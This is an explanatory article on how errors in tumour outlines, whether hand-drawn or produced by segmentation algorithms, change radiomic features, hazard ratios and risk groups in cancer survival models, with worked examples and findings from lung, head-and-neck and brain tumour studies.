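# How errors in automatic tumour outlines affect cancer survival prediction

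## How a tumour outline becomes a survival prediction

A cancer prognosis is an estimate of how long a patient is likely to live, or how likely the tumour is to come back after treatment. Doctors base it mostly on stage, which records how far the cancer has spread, and on what a pathologist finds under the microscope. Patients at the same stage can still fare very differently. For about the past fifteen years, researchers have tried to explain some of that difference with numbers computed from the scans that most cancer patients have anyway. Many of their models require a person or a program to mark where the tumour is as an early step.

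A scan is a three-dimensional grid of small boxes, or voxels, each holding one brightness value. The tumour outline, or mask, is the set of voxels labelled "tumour", and producing it is called segmentation. In *Validation of open-source deep learning segmentation tools for automated glioma volumetry*, Slachta, Halaj and colleagues (2026) report that segmenting one glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, took about 45 minutes with the semi-automatic method their hospital once used and takes about three minutes with newer software. Fully automatic algorithms, mostly neural networks trained on expert masks, need no manual drawing. Their mistakes affect every number calculated from the mask, and the doctor who receives the final risk score may never look at the mask itself.

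### One patient, from scan to risk group

*Preoperative CT deep learning of tumor and visceral adipose tissue* (Wei, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built to predict whether colorectal cancer would return after surgery. Patients had a CT scan in the two weeks before the operation. A radiologist outlined the tumour by hand to make a mask, which a more senior colleague reviewed. Software then cut out a box around the mask with a margin of 12 voxels and rescaled it to 80 voxels on each side. A neural network took the masked scan and the mask as input and produced a single number, the tumour score.

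Another network similarly scores the abdominal fat, using an automatically drawn mask. A formula then weights the two scores and adds seven ordinary clinical findings, including a blood marker and spread to lymph nodes, to give the patient's risk score. Patients below 0.486 count as low risk, those above 1.560 as high risk, and those in between as intermediate. The researchers set these cut-offs on 705 patients from one hospital and applied them unchanged to 664 patients at two others.

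What can be outlined depends on the type of scan. CT records how strongly each point absorbs X-rays, which is close to a map of density. Many tumours are about as dense as the organ around them, so hospitals usually inject an iodine-based contrast agent. Without it, liver lesions barely stand out from healthy tissue (Elbatel, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026, *TriALS*).

MRI records signals from hydrogen nuclei in a strong magnetic field, and different scanner settings produce different images of the same tissue. In a glioma, a tumour that arises in the brain's supporting cells, an image taken after a contrast injection brightens the part where blood vessels leak. Another type of image, called FLAIR, shows the swelling and infiltrated tissue around it.

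FDG-PET shows metabolism. The patient receives a radioactive form of sugar, and tissue that consumes a lot of sugar appears bright on the scan. Healthy salivary glands, muscles and tonsils also appear bright, which is one reason tumours of the head and neck are hard to outline on PET.

### Three ways a mask enters a model

The simplest use of a mask is to measure the tumour's volume, by multiplying the number of voxels by the volume of each. On PET this gives the metabolic tumour volume, a known predictor of survival in several cancers, which depends heavily on where the border is drawn. Pirson, Delahaut and colleagues (2026), in *PET Tumour Segmentation in Head and Neck Cancer*, measured 154 tumours with four rules from one commercial program. Keeping every voxel above 41% of the tumour's peak uptake gave a median volume of 7 mL, while keeping every voxel above a fixed uptake value of 3.0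 gave 17 mL. The other two rules gave 9 and 12 mL. A survival model fitted to volumes from one rule will therefore receive quite different numbers if another rule is used.

Software can also apply fixed formulas to the region inside a mask to compute radiomic features, which are numbers that describe the region's intensity, shape or texture. *Robust Radiomics Feature Quantification Using Semiautomatic Volumetric Segmentation* (Parmar, Rios Velazquez and colleagues, 2014) computed 56 of them for each lung tumour: 15 for intensity (such as the average brightness), 8 for shape and 33 for texture, meaning how brightness varies from one voxel to the next. *Live(r) Die* (2025), a paper on colorectal cancer that has spread to the liver, gives the usual steps as acquiring the image, segmenting it, extracting the features, reducing their number and fitting a model. A radiomic signature is a fixed,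 weighted set of features that serves as a risk score. Every feature in it depends on the mask. For example, an outline that spills into healthy lung adds dark, air-filled voxels to the average brightness and changes the measured shape.

In other models the mask only locates the tumour. Software crops a patch of the scan around it, and a neural network analyses the whole patch, including the tissue around the tumour. A ragged mask edge should matter little because the patch stays nearly the same, but a mask on the wrong structure gives the network the wrong part of the body. The colorectal model uses its mask both to place the patch and as an input to the network. Because software rescales every patch to the same size, a few stray mask voxels far from the tumour would enlarge the patch and make the tumour smaller within it.

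### How far two outlines differ

The usual measure of agreement between two masks is the Dice score, which is twice the volume they share divided by the sum of their volumes. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical masks. Two outlines of 10 mL each that share 8 mL have a Dice score of 16/20, or 0.8. The same boundary error lowers the score more for a small tumour than for a large one. Widening the outline of a round tumour 2 cm across by 1 mm on all sides gives a Dice score of 0.86 against the original, while the same change to a tumour 6 cm across gives 0.95.

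Surface distance measures the gap between the two borders in millimetres, either as an average or near its worst. A common near-worst measure is the 95% Hausdorff distance: 95% of the points on one border lie within this distance of the other. Surface distance complements overlap measures such as the Dice score, which can be good even when parts of the border are far off. *Automated segmentation of pediatric neuroblastoma on multi-modal MRI* (Buser, Simons and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, in which the winning algorithm had a respectable median Dice score of 0.82 but a median 95% Hausdorff distance of 7.7 mm.

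All such scores need a reference mask, usually drawn by an expert, and experts disagree. When two abdominal radiologists independently outlined liver lesions on contrast CT for Elbatel and colleagues, their average Dice score was 0.742. In most of the 16 cases, they either matched almost perfectly or disagreed about whether there was a lesion at all. The best algorithm in the same study averaged 0.754 against the reference masks at three hospitals, so it matched the reference about as well as a second expert would have. The human figure is only a rough guide because it comes from 16 cases.

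For other tumours, experts disagree about where the tumour ends. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Interobserver variability in organ delineation on radiotherapy treatment planning for nasopharyngeal carcinoma*, had four physicians outline the same twelve tumours at the back of the nose. On average, the largest volume outlined for a patient was 3.6 times the smallest. An automatic mask that differs from one expert's reference may therefore be wrong, or it may be closer to another expert's outline.

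For prediction, it matters whether the features computed from the mask stay stable when someone redraws it. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures the share of a feature's variation that comes from real differences between patients. An ICC of 0.9 for volume means that 90% of the variation comes from differences in tumour size between patients and 10% from redrawing. By a common grading, an ICC of 0.9 or above is excellent, 0.75 to 0.9 good, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate and anything lower poor. Parmar and colleagues found an average ICC of 0.77 across their features when five physicians outlined tumours by hand, and 0.85 when three observers used a semi-automatic tool.

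A high ICC can mislead because it rises when patients vary a lot. Pirson and colleagues obtained an ICC of 0.989 between two readers with the most operator-dependent of the four PET methods. But the expected difference between those readers was up to 4.5 mL, and the median tumour volume by that method was 9 mL.

### How good a prediction is

Survival statistics have to account for censored patients, the many who are still alive when a study stops following them. *Tutorial on survival modeling with applications to omics data* (Zhao, Zobolas and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five patients. Two died, after 4 and 9 years, and three were alive at last contact, after 1, 5 and 11 years. Counting only the patient followed past ten years as a survivor gives a ten-year survival rate of 20%, but three of the five actually lived that long, so the true rate was 60%.

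The Kaplan-Meier curve makes better use of the incomplete records. At each death, it drops by the fraction of patients still under observation who died. One of the four patients under observation died at year 4, so the curve falls to 75%. One of the two still under observation died at year 9, so it halves to 37.5%. The log-rank test compares such curves between groups of patients and gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the groups had the same survival. For the three risk groups in the colorectal study, that probability was below 0.001 at every hospital.

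To relate survival to a predictor, most studies use a Cox model. It works with the hazard, which is the rate at which the event (death, say, or relapse) occurs at a given moment among patients who have not yet had it:

h(t | X) = h₀(t) · exp(βX)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline hazard common to all patients, X is the predictor and β is its weight. The hazard ratio, exp(β), is the factor by which the rate is multiplied when X rises by one unit. The tumour score of Wei and colleagues had a hazard ratio of 2.02 after adjustment for the other predictors, so a patient who scored one standard deviation higher relapsed at about twice the rate. Because X is in the exponent, an error in X multiplies the predicted rate.

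The C-index measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the share of comparable pairs in which the patient with the higher predicted risk had the event earlier. Only four of the ten possible pairs among the five patients above are comparable, because the records don't show who died first in the other six. A model that orders three of the four correctly has a C-index of 0.75, and random guessing gives about 0.5. The AUC is a similar measure for yes-or-no outcomes. It is the chance that a patient who had the event scores higher than one who did not. At one of the two outside hospitals, the colorectal model had an AUC of 0.836 for relapse within two years, so it scored the relapsing patient higher in about 84% of pairs in which one patient relapsed and the other did not.

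Both measures depend only on the order of patients' predicted risks, so doubling every risk would change neither, even though the predictions would then be wrong. How closely predicted risks match observed rates is a separate property called calibration, which studies report far less consistently than the C-index.

### Refitting the model or leaving it alone

If a hospital has a survival model built on hand-drawn masks and wants to switch to automatic ones, researchers can test the change in two ways. In a refitted comparison, they train the model once on each kind of mask and compare the results, which shows whether automatic masks still contain the information needed for prediction. *Radiomics and Deep Learning Interplay for Predicting MGMT Methylation in Glioblastoma* makes this kind of comparison for a genetic marker, not for survival, by training its classifier separately on features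 from manual and automatic masks. In a fixed-model test, researchers keep the weights and cut-offs that came from one kind of mask and feed in the other, which shows whether the existing model still works after the switch.

The answers can differ because refitting can compensate for much of the error in the outlines. If an algorithm always draws tumours a fifth too small, a refitted model learns a larger weight per millilitre and predicts just as well, while an unchanged model underestimates the risk of every patient for whom a larger volume predicts worse survival. If automatic borders make a few texture features unreliable, refitting can replace them with more stable ones.

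Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, studied this in general terms, using simulated patients and a predictor measured with different precision in different settings. Whenever they re-estimated the model on the new measurement, its calibration was perfect on those data. When they applied a one-predictor model unchanged to noisier measurements, the AUC fell from 0.745 to 0.655 and the predicted risks became far too extreme. When they applied a model built on noisy measurements to precise ones, it ranked patients better, with the AUC rising from 0.655 to 0.745, but its predicted risks were much too close to the average. A better segmentation algorithm could miscalibrate an old model in the same way.

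Those simulations concerned yes-or-no outcomes. Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, ran similar simulations for Cox models at the point where a clinic starts to use them. The AUC fell from 0.74 to as low as 0.58, mostly because of random error. A constant shift in the predictor barely changed the AUC, but it made the predicted risks too high or too low for all patients. For gliomas that doctors follow over time, Slachta and colleagues similarly distinguish random outline errors, which tend to average out over repeated scans, from a consistent bias, which can push a patient over the threshold for "progression" when the tumour has not changed.

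Real outline errors are more complicated than the simulated ones. They cluster in small or faint tumours and may correlate with the outcome. If an algorithm fails most often on the ragged tumours that are also the most dangerous, its errors carry some prognostic information. A refitted model could use that information, but a fixed one would probably be misled by the errors.

A clinic that adopts a finished model uses it as in the fixed-model test. It receives the weights and cut-offs ready-made and rarely has the years of follow-up needed to refit them. Wei and colleagues ran a small test of this kind, in which a second radiologist redrew the tumours of 30 patients and the team ran the new masks through the locked model. The median Dice score between old and new masks was 0.984, far higher than the liver radiologists achieved, perhaps partly because the study had excluded tumours too small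 to outline reliably. The final risk score had an excellent ICC of 0.953, but only 23 of the 30 patients stayed in the same risk group. The cut-offs divide the training patients into thirds, so a fair number of patients lie close to a cut-off, and a slight change in score can move them into another group. The sample was small, and the test was mild because automatic masks seldom match a reference as closely as these two careful radiologists matched each other.

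## A worked example of one tumour outlined wrongly in several ways

This example uses a spherical tumour with a radius of 15 mm. Its volume is 4/3 · π · 15³ = 14,137 mm³, or 14.1 cm³ (1 cm³ is 1 mL). An expert's reference mask matches it exactly, and four algorithms each make one mistake. The first puts the border 2 mm too far out all the way round, an error called dilation. The second puts it 2 mm too far in, which is called erosion. The third draws a sphere of the right size but 3.8 mm to one side. The fourth outlines the tumour perfectly but misses a separate cancerous lymph node of 5 cm³, which brings the correct total for that patient to 19.1 cm³.

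| Mistake | Correct volume | Volume in the mask | Volume error | Dice score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border 2 mm too far out | 14.1 cm³ | 20.6 cm³ | +46% | 0.81 |
| Border 2 mm too far in | 14.1 cm³ | 9.2 cm³ | −35% | 0.79 |
| Mask shifted by 3.8 mm | 14.1 cm³ | 14.1 cm³ | 0 | 0.81 |
| Lymph node missed | 19.1 cm³ | 14.1 cm³ | −26% | 0.85 |

The four Dice scores are close, and the mask that misses a whole lymph node has the highest. The average distance between the borders doesn't distinguish the mistakes much better. It is 2 mm for the dilated and eroded masks and 1.9 mm for the shifted one. The 95% Hausdorff distance does show the missed node. About a third of the reference border belongs to the node, so if the node's centre lies 5 cm from the tumour's, the distance is about 4 cm, compared with 2 to 4 mm for the other masks.

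### How much volume error a Dice score allows

A Dice score does put a limit on the volume error. Call the Dice score d, and let k be the volume of the mask divided by the volume of the reference. The overlap of two masks can't be larger than the smaller of them, so

d ≤ 2 · min(k, 1) / (k + 1)

If the mask is too large, k is above 1 and this becomes d ≤ 2/(k + 1), which rearranges to k ≤ (2 − d)/d. If the mask is too small, it becomes d ≤ 2k/(k + 1), or k ≥ d/(2 − d). Together:

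d/(2 − d) ≤ k ≤ (2 − d)/d

A Dice score of 0.81 can therefore occur with any volume from 68% to 147% of the correct one. The dilated mask, the eroded mask and the mask without the node have volumes exactly at the limits for their Dice scores, because each either contains the correct mask or lies wholly inside it. The shifted mask has the correct volume.

Zhang and Bagci derived a slightly different form of this bound in *Segmentation Quality and Volumetric Accuracy in Medical Imaging* (2024). They calculated that a Dice score must be at least 0.952 to guarantee a volume error below 10% in every patient. They also plotted the errors of a standard segmentation network on nine tasks, from brain tumours to the spleen, and most were well inside the limits. *Large-Scale Multi-Center CT and MRI Segmentation of Pancreas with Deep Learning* (2024) applies the same bound to the pancreas. It treats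 volume errors of 10–20% as often tolerable in population and diagnostic studies and concludes that a Dice score near 0.90 is acceptable. At 0.90, the bound allows errors from −18% to +22%.

Zhang and Bagci then wrongly apply the bound to averages, putting the mean Dice score into the formula to limit the mean volume error. Suppose one patient has a perfect mask and another has a mask that contains the tumour but has three times its volume. The Dice scores are 1 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.75, for which the formula gives a maximum average error of 67%. The actual errors are 0 and 200%, an average of 100%. Studies mostly report the mean Dice score, which can understate the volume errors caused by a few very bad masks.

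### From the volume to the predicted risk

The effect of these errors on a prediction depends on the weight the model gives to volume. Kovacs, Håkansson and colleagues (2026) examined a Danish model for head and neck cancer in *Non-inferiority of automated deep learning-based [18F]FDG PET/CT tumour volume*. The model has a hazard ratio of 1.57 for relapse in or near the original site per unit of the natural logarithm of volume, which corresponds to a tumour with 2.7 times the volume. The weight β is ln 1.57, or 0.451, so a mask with k times the correct volume multiplies the predicted hazard by k to the power 0.451.

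The dilated mask multiplies the predicted hazard by 1.18, the eroded mask by 0.82 and the missed node by 0.87. The shifted mask leaves it unchanged. If the correct risk of relapse within three years were 25%, the dilated mask would raise the predicted risk to 29% and the eroded mask would lower it to 21%, ignoring deaths from other causes.

These changes are modest for such large volume errors. The logarithm and the low weight dampen the effect, so even a Dice score of 0.5, which allows a mask up to three times the tumour's true volume, can't raise this model's hazard by more than a factor of 1.64. An outline error can do more harm in another model. The same study's model for distant metastasis has a hazard ratio of 2.35 per log unit, so the dilated mask multiplies its hazard by 1.38.

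### The same errors across many patients

An error in one patient's predicted risk may have little effect on a study of several hundred patients. The pattern of errors across the cohort matters more, and it can separately affect the ranking of the patients (the C-index), the effect size (the hazard ratio) and the number of patients on the wrong side of a cut-off.

An algorithm that underestimates every tumour's volume by a fifth lowers the logarithm of every volume by the same 0.22. This leaves the order of the patients, and so the C-index, unchanged. Refitting wouldn't change the hazard ratio per log unit either, because a Cox model compares patients with one another and the constant cancels out. Without refitting, every predicted hazard is about 10% too low. If a clinic counts tumours above 30 cm³ as high risk, a tumour's true volume now has to exceed 37.5 cm³ for it to be classed as high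 risk. In a cohort with a median volume of 30 cm³ and normally distributed log volumes with a standard deviation of 1, about 9% of all patients would drop out of the high-risk group.

An error of constant width affects small tumours more than large ones. Drawing the border 2 mm too far out multiplies the measured volume of a tumour of 5 mm radius by 2.7 and its predicted hazard by 1.58. For a tumour of 30 mm radius, the same error raises the volume by 21% and the hazard by only 9%. The larger tumour still has the larger measured volume, so a model that uses only volume ranks these patients correctly. If the model also includes stage or smoking, the extra risk given to small tumours can change the order of two patients. The error also reduces the difference in log volume between these two tumours from 5.4 to 4.6, so an unchanged model will understate the difference in risk. The Cox simulations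 of Luijken and colleagues included a predictor whose scale was stretched or compressed in this way, by factors between 0.5 and 2. When this was the only error, the AUC barely changed, but the predicted risks became less accurate the further the factor was from 1.

**Random error.** Now suppose that the errors vary from patient to patient, with some masks too large and others too small. If researchers fit a model to these volumes, the weight for volume shrinks towards zero. A tumour with an unusually large measured volume probably is large, but it is also more likely than most to have had its volume overestimated, so the best guess of its true size lies closer to the average. If σ²x is the variance of the true log volumes and σ²u the variance of the errors, the best guess moves away from the average by only a fraction

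R = σ²x / (σ²x + σ²u)

of the distance that the measured value does. The fitted weight is then about R · β. R is the reliability ratio, which is the same quantity as the ICC. With the model above, an ICC of 0.9 would reduce the hazard ratio from 1.57 to 1.50, an ICC of 0.75 to 1.40 and an ICC of 0.5 to 1.25.

This formula is exact for ordinary linear regression but an approximation for the Cox model. *Cox's Proportional Hazards Model under Covariate Measurement Error* (Augustin and Schwarz, 2001) states that, for the approximation to hold, the true values and the errors should be normally distributed, the errors must be independent of the true values and carry no information about the outcome, and the event should be rare. If the event is common, high-risk patients leave the group under observation early, and the relation between measured and true volume among those who remain changes over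 time. In the paper's simulations, the formula was still fairly accurate when events were not rare, and the weight shrank to about half when the error variance equalled the variance of the true values, as the formula predicts.

Random error also damages the ranking, but the C-index may fall only slightly. If log volume, with a standard deviation of 1, is the only predictor and follow-up is complete, the model above has a C-index of about 0.62, which falls to about 0.59 at an ICC of 0.5. A study of a few hundred patients could easily miss that drop, yet at the same ICC a quarter of patients are on the wrong side of a cut-off at the median. Even at an ICC of 0.9, one patient in ten is. The same arithmetic makes the result of the redrawing test by Wei and colleagues less surprising. With an ICC of 0.953 and two cut-offs, one would expect five or six of the 30 patients to change risk group, and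 seven did.

The weight for volume can shrink much more than you would expect from the ICC if the model contains other predictors related to volume, such as tumour stage, which partly depends on size. If stage accounts for 80% of the variance in log volume, and the error variance is a tenth of the total true variance, the ICC is 1/1.1, or 0.91. But because the model already includes stage, the weight for volume depends on the 20% of the variance that stage doesn't explain, and there the ratio is 0.2/0.3, or 0.67. Volume loses a third of its weight, and stage picks up part of that loss.

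*Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* reports an extreme case from simulated data on blood pressure and creatinine, a marker of kidney function. When the researchers made blood pressure depend on age, which was also in the model, the reliability of the blood pressure measurements rose to as much as 0.98, but the estimated effect of blood pressure was still 62.5% too small.

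With several imprecise predictors, a weight can even grow. Li and Ryan (2004), in *Survival Analysis With Heterogeneous Covariate Measurement Error*, proved that random error shrinks the weights in a Cox model and never reverses their sign, provided that all the predictors and all the errors are independent of one another. They then gave counterexamples with two predictors whose true weights are 1 and 3.6:

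- If the predictors have a correlation of 0.9 and each has an error variance of 0.4 (against a true variance of 1), the smaller weight rises from 1 to 1.64 and the larger falls to 2.16.
- If the correlation is −0.9, the smaller weight becomes −0.61, so a harmful factor looks protective.
- If the predictors are independent but their errors are negatively correlated, the smaller weight rises to 1.21.

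Correlated errors are the normal situation in a radiomic signature, because one misplaced border changes many features at once.

So far we have assumed that the errors are unrelated to the patient's outcome. Imagine 100 patients with tumours of 20 cm³, of whom 30 relapse, and 100 with tumours of 40 cm³, of whom 40 relapse. Aggressive tumours often have a core of dead tissue, and an algorithm that leaves it out might halve the measured volume of 15 of the large tumours that relapse. The data would then contain 115 "small" tumours with 45 relapses (39%) and 85 "large" ones with 25 (29%), so large tumours would appear safer. If the algorithm instead wrongly includes inflamed tissue and doubles the measured volume of 15 small tumours that relapse, the rates become 18% and 48%, and volume seems far more important than it is.

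Misclassification can be related to the outcome even though the algorithm drew the masks years before anyone knew it. Van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, list the belief that blind measurement prevents such errors among five common myths about measurement error. They add that sorting a continuous measurement into groups can make its errors related to the outcome when they were not before. With tumour volume, a small error mostly misclassifies patients close to the cut-off. Those just below it have a higher risk than the rest of the low-risk group, so the misclassified patients are not a random selection from that group.

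### Features other than volume

Many models use other radiomic features besides volume, and outline errors can change these much more or much less than they change volume. Shape features depend only on the mask. For the spherical tumour, the 2 mm dilation increases the volume by 46%, the surface area by 28% and the diameter by 13%, but leaves the sphericity, a measure of roundness, unchanged. A line of voxels 1 mm wide that sticks out 15 mm from the tumour adds only 0.1% to the volume and hardly alters the Dice score, but it increases the longest diameter from 30 to 45 mm. A ragged border adds a lot of surface area but little volume.

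First-order features, which describe intensity, change most when the mask includes surrounding tissue. Suppose the tumour is in the lung. It might average 40 on the CT density scale, where water is 0 and air is −1,000, and the lung around it might average −800. The eroded mask contains only tumour, so its average stays at 40. The dilated mask is 31% lung, so its average falls to −223. The shifted mask has exactly the right volume, but its average is −119. The median changes far less, because more than half the voxels in each mask are still tumour, but the standard deviation rises from perhaps 20 to almost 400 in the dilated mask.

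*Radiomics in Medical Imaging* defines contrast, a common texture feature, as the sum of (i − j)² · P(i, j), where P(i, j) is the share of neighbouring pairs with grey levels i and j. With voxels of 1 mm and grey levels 25 units wide, about 7% of the neighbouring pairs in the dilated mask straddle the edge of the tumour. Each contributes a squared difference of more than 1,100, so the contrast ends up near 80, compared with one or two inside the tumour. A real scan blurs the edge and reduces the effect, but the feature would still mostly measure the edge rather than the tumour's texture.

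Measurements on patients broadly agree with this. In *Inter-Observer Reproducibility of [18F]FDG PET/CT Radiomic Features in Primary Breast Carcinoma* (Mitoi, Mititelu and colleagues, 2026), two physicians outlined the same 42 breast tumours on PET, with an average Dice score of 0.847. The median ICC was 0.988 for first-order features and 0.984 for contrast-type texture features. Shape features varied most widely, and those based on the tumour's maximum extension had ICCs of only 0.10 to 0.25. Both physicians started from the same automatic threshold and corrected the result by hand, which probably made their masks more alike than two independent drawings would be.

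The results were much less favourable when Zwanenburg, Leger and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing robustness of radiomic features by image perturbation*, altered CT scans and masks by computer. They calculated 4,032 features and counted one as robust only if the whole 95% confidence interval of its ICC was at least 0.90. In 19 patients with head and neck cancer, 97.4% of the features were robust to added image noise, but only 30.8% were robust to growing and shrinking the mask, and 17.8% when the contour was also varied at random. In 31 patients with lung cancer, 95.0% were robust to noise and 32.9% to the most damaging combination, which also shifted the image. They suggest that outlines matter more in the head and neck than in the lung. The two groups of patients were also scanned differently, although that affects the comparison of repeated scans more than the artificial changes to the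 masks.

### When drawing too large costs more than drawing too small

In the model based on log volume, the eroded mask does slightly more harm than the dilated one, because erosion divides the hazard by 1.21 while dilation multiplies it by 1.18. For brightness features, the lung example suggests that dilation does more harm. Mulvany, Griffiths-King and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of segmentation strategies on radiomic feature stability*, tested this on MRI scans of 106 children with brain tumours. The scans measured how freely water moves in the tissue, and water moves less freely where cells are densely packed. The team drew careful reference masks, then eroded and dilated them by one, two and three pixels in each slice, and calculated 19 first-order features each time.

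One pixel of dilation moved the features by an average of 0.61 standard deviations (measured across the patients), and one pixel of erosion by 0.25. Dilation had the significantly larger effect on 18 of the 19 features. As in the lung example, the standard deviation within the mask changed a lot, moving by 1.19 after dilation and 0.33 after erosion, while the median moved by 0.09 and 0.06. The difference between dilation and erosion was largest for pilocytic astrocytomas, slow-growing tumours in which water moves relatively freely. Dilating their masks brought in normal brain, where water moves less freely, and fluid-filled cysts, where it moves more freely. The other two common types, medulloblastoma and ependymoma, resemble the tissue around them more closely, so the added voxels changed the features less.

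The team then trained a classifier to tell these three types apart in 69 of the children, a diagnostic task that used no survival data. When they applied the classifier trained on the reference masks to altered masks, accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points with one pixel of erosion and by 5.6 with one pixel of dilation. When they trained a new classifier on each kind of mask, accuracy fell by 2.7 points with erosion and by 7.8 with dilation. Retraining helped a little with the eroded masks and not at all with the dilated ones. A plausible reason is that retraining can't recover information lost when healthy tissue is mixed with tumour.

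The classifier results are much weaker evidence than the feature measurements. One child out of 69 is 1.4 percentage points, so the gap between 3.8 and 5.6 is little more than one child. Mulvany and colleagues report margins of error of about one point, but these come from running the same training 100 times and reflect only the randomness of the algorithm, not the small number of patients. The masks are also artificial, because the computer included an obvious pocket of fluid that even a person drawing too generously would avoid. The study also left out nine children with diffuse tumours because their borders were unclear, but outlines are likely to differ most on those tumours.

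Training on the reference, eroded and dilated masks together, and keeping only five features that were both stable and useful, reduced the losses to 1.4 points for erosion and 2.9 for dilation. The five features were the median, the mean, the 10th and 90th percentiles and the root mean square. Mulvany and colleagues recommend leaving out doubtful border regions when the task is diagnosis. They don't extend that advice to survival prediction, since the swelling and infiltrated tissue just outside a tumour may help to predict survival.

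## Lung cancer CT features measured again on different outlines

The arithmetic on the spherical tumour suggests that features tied to size should withstand a redrawn border better than features tied to shape or the tumour's edge. Lung cancer is a good place to check this in real patients, because several research teams have measured the same public scans with different outlines.

These scans come from LUNG1, a collection in The Cancer Imaging Archive, which is a public repository of medical images. The archive lists 51,195 CT images from 422 patients with non-small-cell lung cancer, the most common type. The patients received radiotherapy at a clinic in Maastricht, some with chemotherapy as well. Radiotherapy patients suit this kind of research because a doctor has to outline the tumour anyway to plan the dose. The region inside that outline is the tumour visible on the scan, called the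 gross tumour volume (GTV).

### The four-feature signature

In 2014 Hugo Aerts and colleagues used LUNG1 to build what became the best-known radiomic signature. They first checked whether each of 440 features came out the same on two CT scans taken about 15 minutes apart in 31 patients, and on masks from five oncologists in another 21 patients. They kept the 100 most stable features, sorted them into four groups (intensity, shape, texture, and texture after filtering), and fitted a Cox model to the best predictor of survival from each group. Putz and Fietkau (2021), in *Vulnerabilitäten bei Radiomics*, a German commentary on the signature, report that its C-index was between 0.65 and 0.69 in three other groups of patients, two of them with head and neck cancer. Three later studies confirmed the signature in further patients.

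The features are:

- **Energy**, the sum of the squared brightness values of all voxels in the mask.
- **Compactness**, which is 36πV²/A³, where V is the tumour's volume and A its surface area. It is 1 for a sphere and lower for any other shape.
- **Grey-level non-uniformity**. Software sorts the brightness values into grey levels and looks for runs, which are unbroken lines of voxels with the same level. If there are r runs in total and r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on at each level, the feature is (r₁² + r₂² + r₃² + …)/r. 
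- **Filtered grey-level non-uniformity**, which uses the same formula after a wavelet filter has kept the fine detail in two directions and the coarse pattern in the third.

The two non-uniformity features, which Aerts and colleagues took as measures of how varied the tissue inside a tumour is, also increase with tumour volume. If a tumour doubles in volume and its texture stays the same, the number of runs at each level doubles, and so does the total, so both features double. Energy also doubles, because it is a sum over twice as many voxels, and only compactness stays the same.

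A slightly more ragged border changes compactness a lot, because the formula cubes the surface area. If an outline has the right volume but 10% too much surface area, compactness falls by 25%.

### The same tumours outlined in Melbourne

*The impact of inter-observer variation in delineation on robustness of radiomics features* (Kothari, Woon and colleagues, 2022) compares two sets of outlines for the same 92 patients. The comparison was largely unplanned. When the team set out to replicate the signature in 2018, the archive had no outlines for these patients, so a radiation oncologist in Melbourne drew them, with help from a lung radiologist where necessary. Neither had access to the patients' records or other scans. The Maastricht outlines for the same patients then appeared online in October 2019.

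The Dice score was below 0.6 in 22 patients. When the team reviewed the poor matches, they found eight in which the Melbourne oncologist had outlined the wrong lesion or included lymph nodes with the main tumour. After they corrected these eight, the median Dice score for all 92 patients was 0.81. They could find the mistakes only because they had another set of masks to compare with, which a hospital using a survival model normally lacks. Their survival results therefore apply to outlines by two doctors who mostly agree about which mass is the tumour, and leave out the worst errors an unsupervised algorithm might make.

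The team calculated more than 1,100 features on both sets of masks, and the median ICC was 0.90. Of the four signature features, energy had an ICC of 0.91, grey-level non-uniformity 0.97, its filtered version 0.95 and compactness only 0.61. The ICC for compactness was 0.47 in a separate group of 20 patients with five manual outlines each.

The team then made a refitted comparison, fitting a Cox model to each feature separately on each set of masks.

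| Feature | ICC | Hazard ratio, Maastricht masks | Hazard ratio, Melbourne masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness | 0.61 | 0.79 (0.63 to 0.99), p = 0.04 | 0.90 (0.72 to 1.12), p = 0.34 |
| Grey-level non-uniformity | 0.97 | 1.31 (1.03 to 1.67), p = 0.03 | 1.28 (1.00 to 1.63), p = 0.05 |

Patients whose tumours were more compact on the Maastricht masks died at a significantly lower rate. On the Melbourne masks, most of that effect disappeared, and the survival curves of patients with more and less compact tumours no longer separated. The effect of grey-level non-uniformity hardly changed. Energy and the filtered feature also gave similar survival curves on both sets of masks.

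Kothari and colleagues conclude that features with a low ICC are more likely to lose their link with survival. Their data fit that conclusion but don't prove it, because only one of the four features was unstable and the change in its hazard ratio could be chance. The confidence intervals for the two masks mostly overlap. The difference between the two log hazard ratios is 0.13, with a standard error of about 0.10, based on a rough calculation from those intervals.

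Random error should produce a change of about this size, though. If the Maastricht masks were exactly right and every disagreement were an error in the Melbourne masks, the weight should shrink to roughly 0.61 of its value, giving a hazard ratio of 0.87. If both doctors were equally imprecise, both hazard ratios should be too close to 1, and the gap between them would be due to chance. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody knows the true tumour border.

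In two patients, compactness differed between the two outlines even though the masks overlapped well. One had a Dice score of 0.90 and a compactness difference of 0.15. For a tumour with a compactness of 0.5, a 13% larger surface at the same volume is enough to lower compactness by 0.15. Lung tumours often have spikes, attached blood vessels or collapsed lung beside them, and doctors disagree about whether to include these. Kothari and colleagues add that the drawing software also matters, because outlining every slice separately gives a rougher surface than outlining a few slices and letting the program fill in the rest.

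The stability of energy is harder to explain. A voxel of ordinary lung at −800 on the CT density scale contributes 640,000 to the sum, and a tumour voxel at 40 contributes 1,600, so one stray lung voxel adds as much as 400 tumour voxels. For the spherical tumour with its border 2 mm too far out, energy would rise more than a hundredfold. An ICC of 0.91 shows that no such rise happened in most patients. Every hand-drawn outline probably includes some lung along its edge, and larger tumours have more edge, so the ranking of patients by energy is preserved.

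### A signature that mostly measures volume

Grey-level non-uniformity, its filtered version and energy all grow with the number of voxels in the mask. In *Vulnerabilities of radiomic signature development*, Welch, McIntosh and colleagues (2019), including Aerts, tested whether these features measure anything else. The team refitted the signature on the lung data and applied it to patients with head and neck cancer, where its C-index was 0.64. They then randomly shuffled the voxels of each scan, which destroys all texture, but left the tumour masks unchanged. The C-index was still 0.64, and tumour volume alone gave the same value.

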